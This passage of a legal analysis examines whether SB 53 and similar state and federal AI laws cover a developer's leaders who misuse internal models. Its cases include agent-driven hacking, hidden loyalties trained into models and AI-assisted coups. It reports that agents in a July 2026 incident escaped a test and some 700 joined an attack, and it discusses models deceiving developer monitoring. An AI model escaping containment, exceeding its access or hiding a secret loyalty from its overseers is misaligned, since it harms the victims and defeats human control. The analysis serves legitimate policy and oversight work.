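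Supporters of coverage could argue that oversight is "meaningful" only if it serves to prevent harm, so someone who watches over his own crime does not provide it. SB 53's finding about malicious uses, which mentions AI-enabled hacking, supports this reading, as does the instruction to construe the act liberally. The argument is weaker for "intervention" and "supervision", which describe what a person does regardless of motive, and the text requires only that the person be human. The Attorney General could credibly make the argument, but the plain reading is stronger.

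The gap matters less before an attack than after one. The definition concerns risk, and a company writing its framework can't know how closely a future chief executive would supervise agents he used to commit a crime. If it is foreseeable that he might leave them unsupervised, the framework has to address that possibility. A control that stops him from launching hundreds of hacking agents would probably also stop him from launching one and watching it. This is the best reason to think that the law still offers some protection in the break-in case.

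Whether a safeguard against runaway agents also restrains the chief executive depends on which safeguard the company chooses. An obvious one is to have a person approve each dangerous action. If the company's rules let the chief executive give that approval, the safeguard doesn't restrain him. His approval also counts as human supervision, which takes his attack outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The company would then have no catastrophic harm to report to Cal OES, and it would have broken its framework only if he ignored some other rule in it.

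### Seven hundred agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test, shows how hard it can be to judge whether oversight is meaningful. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the following month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Someone spending ten seconds on each item would have needed over 190 hours to read them all.

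That case is fairly easy in one respect, because no executive is known to have ordered the attack. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Even if staff were supervising the test, it is hard to say that they meaningfully supervised the attack.

Suppose instead that an executive had ordered the attack and read a one-page summary every evening. He would have directed the campaign while seeing almost none of the individual acts. SB 53 doesn't specify whether supervision must reach those acts or whether control over the campaign's general course is enough. It is also unclear whether supervision counts as human when software reads the messages and alerts him to a few of them. The two versions of the break-in are easy to tell apart when a patient user works with a single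 model, but with hundreds of agents, most real conduct would fall somewhere between them.

### Weapons

The clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has no condition about human oversight. Such a condition would make little sense, because "assistance" implies that the model is helping somebody. The definition therefore covers a chief executive who has an unreleased model guide him step by step through making a pathogen, even though he supervises the model, if the pathogen could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

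A large developer's framework therefore has to manage the risk that anyone inside the company, at any rank, uses a model to make such a weapon. "Catastrophic risk" is not limited to models that act on their own, and a developer's leaders are not exempt as a class. SB 53 could thus cover part of the coup scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, in which a small group develops weapons in secret.

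The clause also weakens the argument for reading "meaningful" generously. The drafters wrote it to cover harm that people direct, but they limited it to four kinds of weapon, which do not include explosives, armed drones or software for attacking military networks. Help does not count if the model only repeats information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, though expert guidance on a new pathogen would usually go beyond that.

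### The exclusions

SB 53's definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", however large the harm. This exclusion would not protect the chief executive in the break-in case, because raiding federal agencies is not a federal activity. It would apply if an agency lawfully used the company's model in its own cyber operation. It does not cover illegal government operations, although a state official would rarely be in a good position to decide which secret operations are illegal.

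The exclusion matters more as a government relies more on one developer. If the state came to depend on a company's models for strategic work, as in Stix and colleagues' scenario, a growing share of what the models do would be lawful federal activity, and the act would not cover the resulting risks.

Under a separate provision, section 5(d), the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A contract that forbade the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about a classified model would presumably override the duty to send Cal OES a summary of the risks from using that model internally. The developer's other duties would remain. Because the developer's leaders negotiate these contracts, they have some influence over which duties bind them, but only if a federal agency agrees and the conflict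 is strict.

The legislative record explains little about why these limits exist. The Assembly committee lists the exclusions for equity, lawful federal activity and publicly available information among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. In its analysis, the committee gives no separate argument for the federal exclusion or the equity rule and doesn't discuss section 5(d). Possible reasons are that a state has little power to regulate the federal government and that, without the equity rule, a fall in stock prices might turn a minor incident into a catastrophe. But the record supports only the conclusion that the exclusions were concessions to opponents, and there is no sign that anyone added them to protect leaders who misuse their own models.

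At least one amendment broadened the definition rather than narrowing it. In July 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths, but the final threshold is more than 50. The $1 billion threshold stayed the same.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost exactly. Morrison Foerster describes New York's and California's definitions as the same. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly's version of the RAISE amendment, repeats California's tests, including the four crimes and the condition about human oversight, and also has the equity rule. The Illinois General Assembly's enacted text has the same tests and the same exclusion for lawful federal activity.

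The differences lie outside the definition. California's clause on federal contracts has no counterpart in New York's law or in the engrossed version of the Illinois bill, an earlier text that does contain the equity rule. A developer with a classified contract might therefore have to give New York a summary that it doesn't have to give California, unless federal law overrides New York's.

New York could also reduce the uncertainty by making rules. The office that administers RAISE might specify when supervision of many agents is meaningful, or when several intrusions count as one incident, but it could not remove a condition that the legislature enacted. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027 to the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this mandate doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic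 risk.

### Whether narrow means clear

Defenders of the definition can reply that its narrowness makes it easier to apply. A company can plan for a cyberattack that costs $1 billion, and a court can decide whether one has happened, but both would struggle to apply a duty to prevent "excessive power". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the related point that the catastrophic-risk standard turns abstract debates into a duty of care that "regulators and courts can evaluate".

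This reply is persuasive for the slow-accumulation case. Making money and winning arguments are lawful, and a safety statute that penalised a company for doing them too well would need to distinguish success from domination. SB 53 doesn't draw that distinction, and a judge would have no good way to invent it. If the law should reach such conduct, it has to state the distinction explicitly.

The reply is much weaker for the break-in, because the condition that excludes the supervised version is also one of the least clear parts of the definition. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post, lists "no meaningful human oversight" among the bill's "vague performance standards". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations had a similar complaint about the whistleblower provisions, which rely on the same idea of catastrophic risk. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduces,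 they asked for a "brightline threshold" because they thought the terms too subjective. A definition that covered every cyberattack above the threshold would be broader than the present one and easier to apply.

Even when the risk is clear, SB 53 provides little enforcement. Causing a catastrophe does not itself violate the act, because the penalties apply only to documents, statements, incident reports and the company's own framework. Brookings' "duty of care" is therefore a generous description. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. The company would have that duty only if it had promised to do so in its own framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that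 changes faster than detailed rules can. But that argument supports relying on transparency, and it would apply equally to a wider definition of catastrophic risk.

It would also be hard to prove that a break-in fell within the definition, because the state would need to know what the chief executive saw and approved, hour by hour. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives SB 53 two points out of five for accountability, and argues that real accountability would require ways to trace harm to particular decisions and people. The act doesn't require developers to log who approved an agent's actions, and any such log would belong to the company the chief executive runs. Proof that he approved every step would help a prosecutor convict him of hacking, but it would also give the company a defence under SB 53.

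## Whether to extend safety statutes or rely on other law

Legislators who want to restrain a developer's leaders could add duties to the safety statutes or rely on the criminal, company, competition and election laws that already bind everyone. Supporters of extending the statutes include Forethought, which wants governments to require protections against AI-enabled coups by law, and Stix and colleagues, who propose rules for internal use that a legislature could copy. Supporters of relying on other law have argued for it only in general terms. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. No author appears to have argued that existing law is enough to deal with a chief executive who misuses an unreleased model, and no one seems to have drafted an amendment to SB 53 aimed at such a person.

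### Rules of use, loyalty audits and shared access

Forethought's main recommendations are that developers set rules on legitimate use, audit models for hidden loyalties and share access to capabilities. It asks governments to require these measures through procurement, regulation and legislation.

The rules on use would go into the model's specification, a document that describes how the model should behave and guides its training. The model would have to follow the law and refuse requests to get around the company's security or plant a hidden loyalty in another model. A statute could require developers to train their internal models on such rules, and to log and review what staff ask the models to do. These requirements would fit the break-in case best. A model that refuses to hack would be useless to the chief executive in that case whether or not he supervised it, so nobody would have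 to measure his supervision.

The statute would be weakest on helpful-only models, which comply with requests that the ordinary version would refuse. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve access to them, or letting staff use them only through an interface that records every request. Without a similar provision, the statute would restrict the ordinary version but leave the chief executive free to use the helpful-only one.

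A loyalty audit addresses the hidden-loyalty case by looking for objectives that a model conceals. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An audit requirement would therefore achieve little unless it gave auditors the weights, the training data, the code and the code's change history.

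Forethought also wants developers to make hidden loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review all the code. The developer would also compute a digital fingerprint from each finished model's weights, a short value that changes if anyone alters them, and keep copies in several places. A fingerprint requirement would be easy to comply with and check. It would expose an executive who retrained a finished model, but not one who inserted the loyalty before the developer took the fingerprint.

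Shared access is the most ambitious of these proposals. Forethought says developers should ideally make general strategic and intellectual capabilities available to the public. If that is too dangerous, they should share them with many people inside the company, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A statute might bar a developer from reserving its strongest model for a small group after a short testing period.

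Such a rule would help most in the slow-accumulation case, because the leaders' advantage in trading and persuasion depends on other people lacking the model. But it would make the developer give up much of what it had spent billions to obtain. The developer would resist it far more than a fingerprint requirement, and could fairly object that it applies even when its leaders have done nothing wrong.

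Forethought acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best. It also warns that strict rules would reduce productivity, which would make them harder to adopt and give a power-seeking leader a respectable reason to remove them.

### Usage policies, an oversight board and disclosure

Stix and colleagues say they address their recommendations to companies because their work is limited in scope. They do not claim that companies are the best place to intervene. They also suggest a bargain in which a developer tells the government about its internal systems in return for energy and help with security. Their proposals could still become legal duties with little rewriting.

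An internal usage policy would set out who may use an advanced model and under what conditions, with access tiered by need and possibly by security clearance. If a statute required such a policy, it would have to cover executives and restrict what the model is used for as well as who uses it. The chief executive in the break-in case would then violate the policy as soon as he gave the order. The state would not need to show that losses reached $1 billion, that they came from a single incident or that the model lacked human supervision.

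The proposed oversight consists of an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, with technical monitoring and human review to enforce the company's rules. This would help most in the hidden-loyalty case, where SB 53's protection of weights against "unauthorized modification" may fail because the chief executive can authorize the change himself. A statute that gave the board sole authority over such changes would solve this problem. It would also have to settle who can appoint or dismiss the board's members, since a chief executive who could dismiss them would still control the changes.

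The disclosure proposal would give selected staff and government agencies a system card covering the model's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards before internal use began. In the slow-accumulation case, officials would learn early that the company had a model with unusual abilities in trading and persuasion, but not how the company's leaders were using it. A law aimed at slow accumulation would also need to require the usage information Forethought asks for, including who is using AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power.

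### Two bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers above a computing threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before putting their models on the market.

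The bill applies to a developer as soon as it takes "steps to initiate a training run". But its ban on deployment would not affect the leaders in any of the three hypothetical cases, because deployment in the U.S. Congress's official text includes only access "outside the custody of the developer".

According to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the penalty is $1 million a day and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the penalty also applied to a developer that refused to take part but deployed nothing, a year of refusal would cost $365 million. In the slow-accumulation case, that is about 9% of what the model earns, a substantial expense but one the company could afford. Adding internal use to the definition of "deploy" would close the gap more directly.

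The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more recent bill in the U.S. Congress, expressly addresses internal use, even though it too defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large developers to describe how they decide "whether to internally utilize" a model, without SB 53's condition that the use be extensive. They would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months by default.

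The bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. Safeguards would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and SB 53 has no comparable standard.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, but one addition might change the result in the break-in case. Its weapons clause covers assistance with a "cyber weapon" as well as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with no condition about human oversight. If the code that a model writes to exploit a rival's software is a cyber weapon, the attack could fall under the clause even if the chief executive approves every step. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and the harm thresholds and single-incident test would still apply.

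The FRONTIER Act also covers the hidden-loyalty case better than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a company must report unauthorized changes to weights only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition and requires a report within 72 hours of the company learning enough to believe that a change has occurred. It would still be unclear whether a chief executive's own change counts as unauthorized. The bill's clause on protecting weights also omits SB 53's reference to "internal or external parties", so it is a little less clear that the clause applies to insiders.

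Its most unusual provision allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to "particular persons" or particular purposes, so the Secretary could forbid a named chief executive to use a model while its researchers kept working. Anyone who willfully violated the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. SB 53 has no comparable sanction against an individual leader. But the Secretary would first have to find a catastrophic risk, so the law would still not cover a slow accumulation of power.

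Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass them before then.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, so a federal statute could stop California, New York and Illinois from extending theirs. Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*.

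President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement under which state laws such as Colorado's AI Act would give way where they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The objection is strong, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would still have to persuade a judge that the state's law conflicts with existing federal law.

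The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have a much greater effect. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The bill expressly preserves state criminal law and other laws of general application, so it would remove most state safety duties but keep the laws the alternative view relies on.

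The wording may leave states some room to regulate internal use. The bill's clause on frameworks and policies lists risks from "the development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model, but not from internal use. California could argue that it may still require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of internal use. That argument goes against what the sponsors evidently want, and a court might well reject it.

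On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. Because the federal bill contains no duty aimed specifically at leaders who misuse their models, a state could presumably add one under this version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, the process that Stix and colleagues expect to concentrate power.

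Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. Opinion also doesn't divide neatly by party. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 conference at which Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, opposed a three-year freeze on state laws but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted a single standard for companies that operate in all fifty states. A duty concerning a developer's leaders is a reasonable candidate for such a standard, because a company can move its executives and computers out of a state more easily than it can give up its customers there.

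### Crimes that fit the break-in

Supporters of relying on other law can point out that it already prohibits much of what people fear a power-hungry executive would do. Its penalties apply to the executive personally, and courts have spent decades interpreting its terms. The table lists what a prosecutor or claimant would have to prove under the laws that best fit the three cases and the coup scenarios.

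| Law | What a prosecutor or claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2) | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded his authorized access, and obtained information from a federal agency or any internet-connected computer |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | He knowingly sent a program, code or command and so intentionally caused damage to such a computer without authorization |
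| Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. § 1832 | He knowingly took or copied a trade secret without authorization to benefit someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would injure the owner |
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343 | He used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements, with intent to defraud |
| Directors' duty of oversight, Delaware case law | The directors acted in bad faith, either by making no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks or by consciously ignoring its warnings |
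| Sherman Act, section 2 | The company has monopoly power in a defined market, and gained or kept it by excluding competitors and not through a better product or business skill |
| Ban on corporate contributions, 52 U.S.C. § 30118 | A corporation gave a federal candidate money or anything of value, which includes spending coordinated with the campaign |
| Seditious conspiracy, 18 U.S.C. § 2384 | Two or more people agreed to overthrow the government, or to oppose its authority or seize its property, by force |

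The break-in is the strongest case for relying on other law. If the chief executive chooses the targets and approves each intrusion, he intends the unauthorized access, and he copies trade secrets for his company's benefit. Using a model to do it is no defense, because under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), someone who willfully causes an act is guilty if it would have been a crime for him or another person to do it directly.

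The penalties are also heavier than SB 53's. Stealing trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secrets' value to it, whichever is greater. If the secrets were worth $700 million to his company, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The prosecutor doesn't need to show a loss of $1 billion or decide whether raids on six networks are one incident. The victims can also sue.

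A chief executive who types one instruction on a Friday and goes home is harder to convict, because he could say that he expected the agents to do lawful research. The prosecutor would have to show that he meant them to break in, or that he knew they very probably would and deliberately avoided finding out. His request for his rivals' secret training methods is good evidence, because a lawful search would be unlikely to find them, but it is weaker than a record of him approving each attack.

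If a developer's leader leaves AI agents unsupervised during an attack, the attack comes closer to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the leader's intent becomes harder to prove under computer-crime law. The two laws therefore have nearly opposite gaps. A legislature that relied only on criminal law would give leaders a reason to issue vague instructions and avoid looking at the results.

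If nobody intends an attack, criminal law may have no one to punish. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the conduct of OpenAI's agents in the July incident as something that might be "a string of white-collar felonies" if a human had done it. The column criticises people for largely treating it as a mishap to learn from. Much of the difference in treatment arises because no human ordered the conduct. An executive who had given such an order and kept no record of it would naturally claim the same thing in defence.

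### Hidden loyalties and company law

The hidden-loyalty case fits criminal law less well because the executive has legitimate access to the systems he misuses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. An executive with permission to work on the company's training systems could make the same argument.

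The offence of causing damage fits better. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, and a model that secretly serves someone else has arguably lost its integrity. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an employee who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job gave him access to them. But Thomas deleted files and disabled backups, whereas the altered model works normally for everybody else. A chief executive could also claim the power to authorize the change, a difficulty that also arises under SB 53.

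Wire fraud requires more than disloyalty to an employer, because the Supreme Court held in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) that the crime of depriving others of "honest services" covers only bribes and kickbacks. The prosecutor would have to show that the executive deceived the company to obtain money or property, perhaps the computing power he used for secret training. Forethought warns that inserting a secret loyalty may not be technically illegal and says the rules should prohibit it separately. The warning is probably too pessimistic, given the offence of causing damage, but the uncertainty is a good reason for a legislature to prohibit the conduct explicitly.

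Company law prohibits this conduct much more clearly. Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, and an executive who retrains its most valuable product to serve himself breaches that duty. The company can dismiss and sue him, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone finds out, and a board that depends on him may do nothing. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but they generally have to show that the directors can't be trusted to decide whether to sue.

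Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires directors to watch for serious risks, a duty the Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* (1996). In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in the company's business. Control over the weights is arguably as important to an AI developer, and a board that never asked who could change them might face a similar claim. A 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers have oversight duties too, so a head of security who ignored warnings might also be liable.

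Claims that directors breached their duty to monitor the company rarely succeed. A mediocre monitoring system usually satisfies the duty, because the claimant must prove bad faith. Any damages normally go to the company. The duty also exists to protect the company and its shareholders, who may welcome a model that earns $4 billion a year. Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, but they have no general duty to keep a lawful business from becoming too powerful.

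The attorneys general of Delaware and California went further in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation on certain conditions. Under Delaware's terms, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can require protective measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. California's agreement has similar safety terms.

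These conditions are the nearest existing equivalent to the independent board that Stix and colleagues propose. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release, so it could investigate a suspected hidden loyalty. But halting a release wouldn't stop a leader who never planned to release the model, and the conditions don't expressly require loyalty audits or limit what executives may do with internal models. The committee's chair is barred from the corporation's board, but most of the nonprofit's other directors sat on it at the time of the restructuring, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The arrangement would also be hard to repeat, because the attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI as a charity that needed their consent, and most developers have never been charities.

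### Trading, persuasion and force

In the slow-accumulation case, each part of the conduct falls under a different law, and none covers the whole. Using better forecasts to make money in financial markets is lawful. The trading would become fraud if the model used confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, which the Supreme Court recognised as a form of insider trading in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). An AI developer may be unusually exposed to this charge, because its business customers enter their plans into its products, often under a contractual promise of confidentiality. A prosecutor would still have to trace particular trades to that information.

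Competition law is the only one of these fields that deals directly with economic power, and it allows companies to hold a great deal of it. A company that trades profitably in a hundred markets may not have monopoly power in any of them. If it does dominate one, the government must still show that the company excluded competitors. Forethought makes this point and adds that lawsuits take years and that a chief executive can hide economic power in subsidiaries and allies' companies. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won a finding of liability in August 2024 and obtained an order on remedies in September 2025. In the scenario Stix and colleagues describe, a developer might go through several generations of models in that time.

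Election law covers even less of the persuasion. Since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), corporations have been able to spend unlimited sums on political speech that they do not coordinate with a candidate. If the leaders designed the model's messages with a federal candidate's campaign, the company's work could be an illegal contribution. If they acted alone, they would mainly have to follow disclosure rules, which largely concern election advertising. Months of persuading officials and the public about policy might not violate any of these rules.

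Sedition law applies only to the most extreme coup scenarios, because it requires force. Seditious conspiracy also requires an agreement between at least two people. If a chief executive planned a coup with only AI agents, a court would have to decide whether a model could be a party to that agreement. The executive could still commit rebellion or insurrection, a separate crime that doesn't require a second person. Conspiracy law relies on the fact that people who seize power have always needed help, and Forethought's central concern is that AI could remove that need.

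### Acting early without judging power

Most of these laws apply after someone has done wrong, though some apply before any harm occurs. Attempting to hack a computer is a crime, for example, and a court can order a company to stop. But investigators need a reason to look. In the break-in case, the victims may notice and call the police, but in the hidden-loyalty case there may be nothing to notice until the model acts. If a coup succeeded, there might be no independent prosecutor left to bring a case.

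Forethought also argues for early rules because it expects many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power only if the chance presented itself. In its example, an executive asks an unrestricted model how to achieve his goals, and first thinks of a coup when the model recommends one. The threat of prison might not deter him if the model also explained how to avoid suspicion. A rule against using such a model alone might keep the idea from arising. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a guess about the psychology of a few people, and Forethought makes no claim about how many would want to seize power.

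Supporters of other law can reply that legislators are badly placed to distinguish illegitimate power from commercial success in advance, and that a duty naming political influence as a risk would invite constitutional challenges. But most of what Forethought and Stix and colleagues recommend doesn't require that distinction. A rule that two people must approve a change to the weights, or a duty to log the use of unrestricted models, applies equally to honest and disloyal executives. The state would only have to show that someone had bypassed the procedure.

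Such procedural rules would improve the law most in the hidden-loyalty case, where existing crimes don't fit the conduct well and discovery is unlikely. They would add less in the break-in case, because hacking is already a serious crime, but a log that the chief executive couldn't erase would still help prove what he had ordered. Forethought notes that a court can order a company to hand over such a log as evidence, which gives companies an incentive not to keep one voluntarily.

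In the slow-accumulation case, the board or a government agency might learn through required procedures that the leaders were using the model to trade and to influence politics, but the procedures would give them no power to stop lawful conduct. To prohibit that conduct, a legislature would have to define what makes it wrongful. Competition law is a useful precedent because it has long examined conduct, not size, to distinguish monopolies won by better products from those kept by excluding competitors. A similar rule for AI developers might prohibit trading on customers' data or running political campaigns that conceal their source, but it would still permit a company to become extremely powerful by honest means.

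New rules would also strengthen the government, which Forethought considers another likely source of a coup. Under the FRONTIER Act, one cabinet secretary could restrict a company's use of its own models, subject to notice to Congress within three days and later court review. Officials who received detailed reports on internal use would also learn a lot about the country's most capable systems. Forethought therefore proposes sharing this information with legislators from all major parties as well as the executive branch. Ordinary criminal law carries less of this risk, because a prosecutor has to convince a jury and gains no ongoing control over the company's models.

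## Whose control counts when the leaders are the threat

The hidden-loyalty case, in which an executive secretly has the company's models trained to serve him, fits existing crimes poorly, but it may fall under a part of SB 53 on disobedient models. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A model that secretly serves the executive against the company's board and rules evades the developer's control if the developer is the company, acting through that board and those rules, but not if the executive himself counts as the developer. No court, regulator or commentator appears to have examined the question, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from the act's wording and general company law.

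It matters whose control counts because the part of the definition on evading the developer's control, unlike the part on cyberattacks, has no condition about human oversight. Suppose the executive has his loyal models wreck a rival's data centres, causing $1.5 billion in damage, while hiding the work from his company's monitoring. If those models are evading the developer's control, the attack can count no matter how closely he directs it.

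SB 53 also treats some deception as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA, deception qualifies if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The provision doesn't require an injury or mention users. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If auditors test a model for hidden loyalties and catch it lying, the company could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report the lie, although it would have to report the same lie if the model told it during everyday work.

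### Who the developer is

The argument against coverage starts from the fact that a company can act only through people, usually its chief executive. If he orders the training and the model does what he wants, the developer has the control it chose to have. He is arguably also a "user", a word the act doesn't define. The legislature's findings partly support this view. They list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, which roughly match the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and "loss of control" usually describes a model that pursues its own goals, not one that serves a person.

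On the other side, the act defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and its duties are written for a company with a website, revenue and internal governance. It also classes anyone who controls a developer as the developer's "affiliate". Even a controlling owner is therefore a different person from the developer, and a hired chief executive is even less likely to count as the developer. The developer's control would then mean the company's control through its board, its rules and the staff who apply them. A model that hides its loyalty from the board and those staff evades that control, even if one person inside the company can command it.

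The word "or" also favours coverage, because it suggests that evading the developer's control is enough even when a user is in charge. But a model that refuses a customer's request for a bomb recipe also evades the user's control in a sense, and that refusal isn't dangerous. A court might therefore ask who was entitled to control the model in the matter at hand. For a secret change to the company's own models, that would most naturally be the company.

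Catastrophic risk has to come from the *developer's* development, storage, use or deployment of a model. The company built the original model, keeps the altered version on its servers and has staff who use it every day. All of this is the developer's own activity, whether or not the executive's secret order is. This reduces an apparent contradiction in the case for coverage, which seems to need the executive to count as the company when he trains the model and as an outsider when the model obeys him.

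### When an officer's acts belong to the company

Courts usually decide whether an officer's conduct counts as the company's by applying agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for someone else (the principal). The Ninth Circuit's *4.8 Act of Agent is Act of Principal*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose region includes California, gives the general rule that an agent's act within the scope of his authority is the principal's act. The California Civil Code's *Mutual Obligations Of Principals And Third Persons* (2010) applies a similar rule to knowledge, treating the principal as knowing what the agent knows and ought to pass on. An executive ought to tell his board that he has altered a model, so the rule, taken literally, would treat the company as knowing about the change even if he hid it.

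The "adverse interest exception" exists to prevent such results. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein 2013) describes it as a rule that a principal isn't treated as knowing what an agent learned while acting entirely against the principal's interests. The reasoning is that someone defrauding his employer won't tell the employer about it.

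The word "entirely" makes the exception narrow. Judge Read (2010) gave New York's leading account of it in *Kirschner v KPMG LLP*, writing for the state's highest court. The chief executive of Refco, a brokerage, had arranged loans that hid hundreds of millions of dollars of uncollectible debt. After Refco collapsed, a trustee sued its accountants and other advisers, who replied that the company could not sue over a fraud that was legally its own. Read held that the exception applies only when the agent has "totally abandoned" the principal's interests, as in theft, looting or embezzlement. A selfish motive isn't enough, since officers nearly always have one. The harm a company suffers when a fraud comes to light doesn't count either, because otherwise a company could disown any fraud once someone discovered it.

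Other courts have been similarly strict. In 2009, Delaware's Court of Chancery, applying New York law, held that senior officers accused of falsifying the insurer AIG's accounts had not totally abandoned the company, although the affair cost it over $1.6 billion in fines and other expenses. In *Uecker v. Zentil* (Simons, 2016), a California court barred a bankruptcy trustee from suing a lawyer accused of helping a company's managers commit fraud. The court relied on the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, which stops one wrongdoer from suing another.

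A company may be liable for its leader's fraud even when he stole from the company. The founder and chief executive of ChinaCast, an education company, moved $120 million of its money into outside accounts while assuring investors that it was healthy. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit attributed his fraudulent intent to the company. It refused to apply the adverse interest exception because he had acted with apparent authority and innocent third parties had relied on what he said, as Securities Law Alert's *Ninth Circuit* (2015) explains. A Harvard Law Review comment, *In re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, criticises the ruling for shifting losses onto other innocent shareholders, whom the founder had already robbed. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a jury instruction updated in August 2026, a company may also be liable if it ratified or knowingly benefited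 from the agent's acts, or if the agent was the sole officer in charge.

### Whether a secret loyalty is total abandonment

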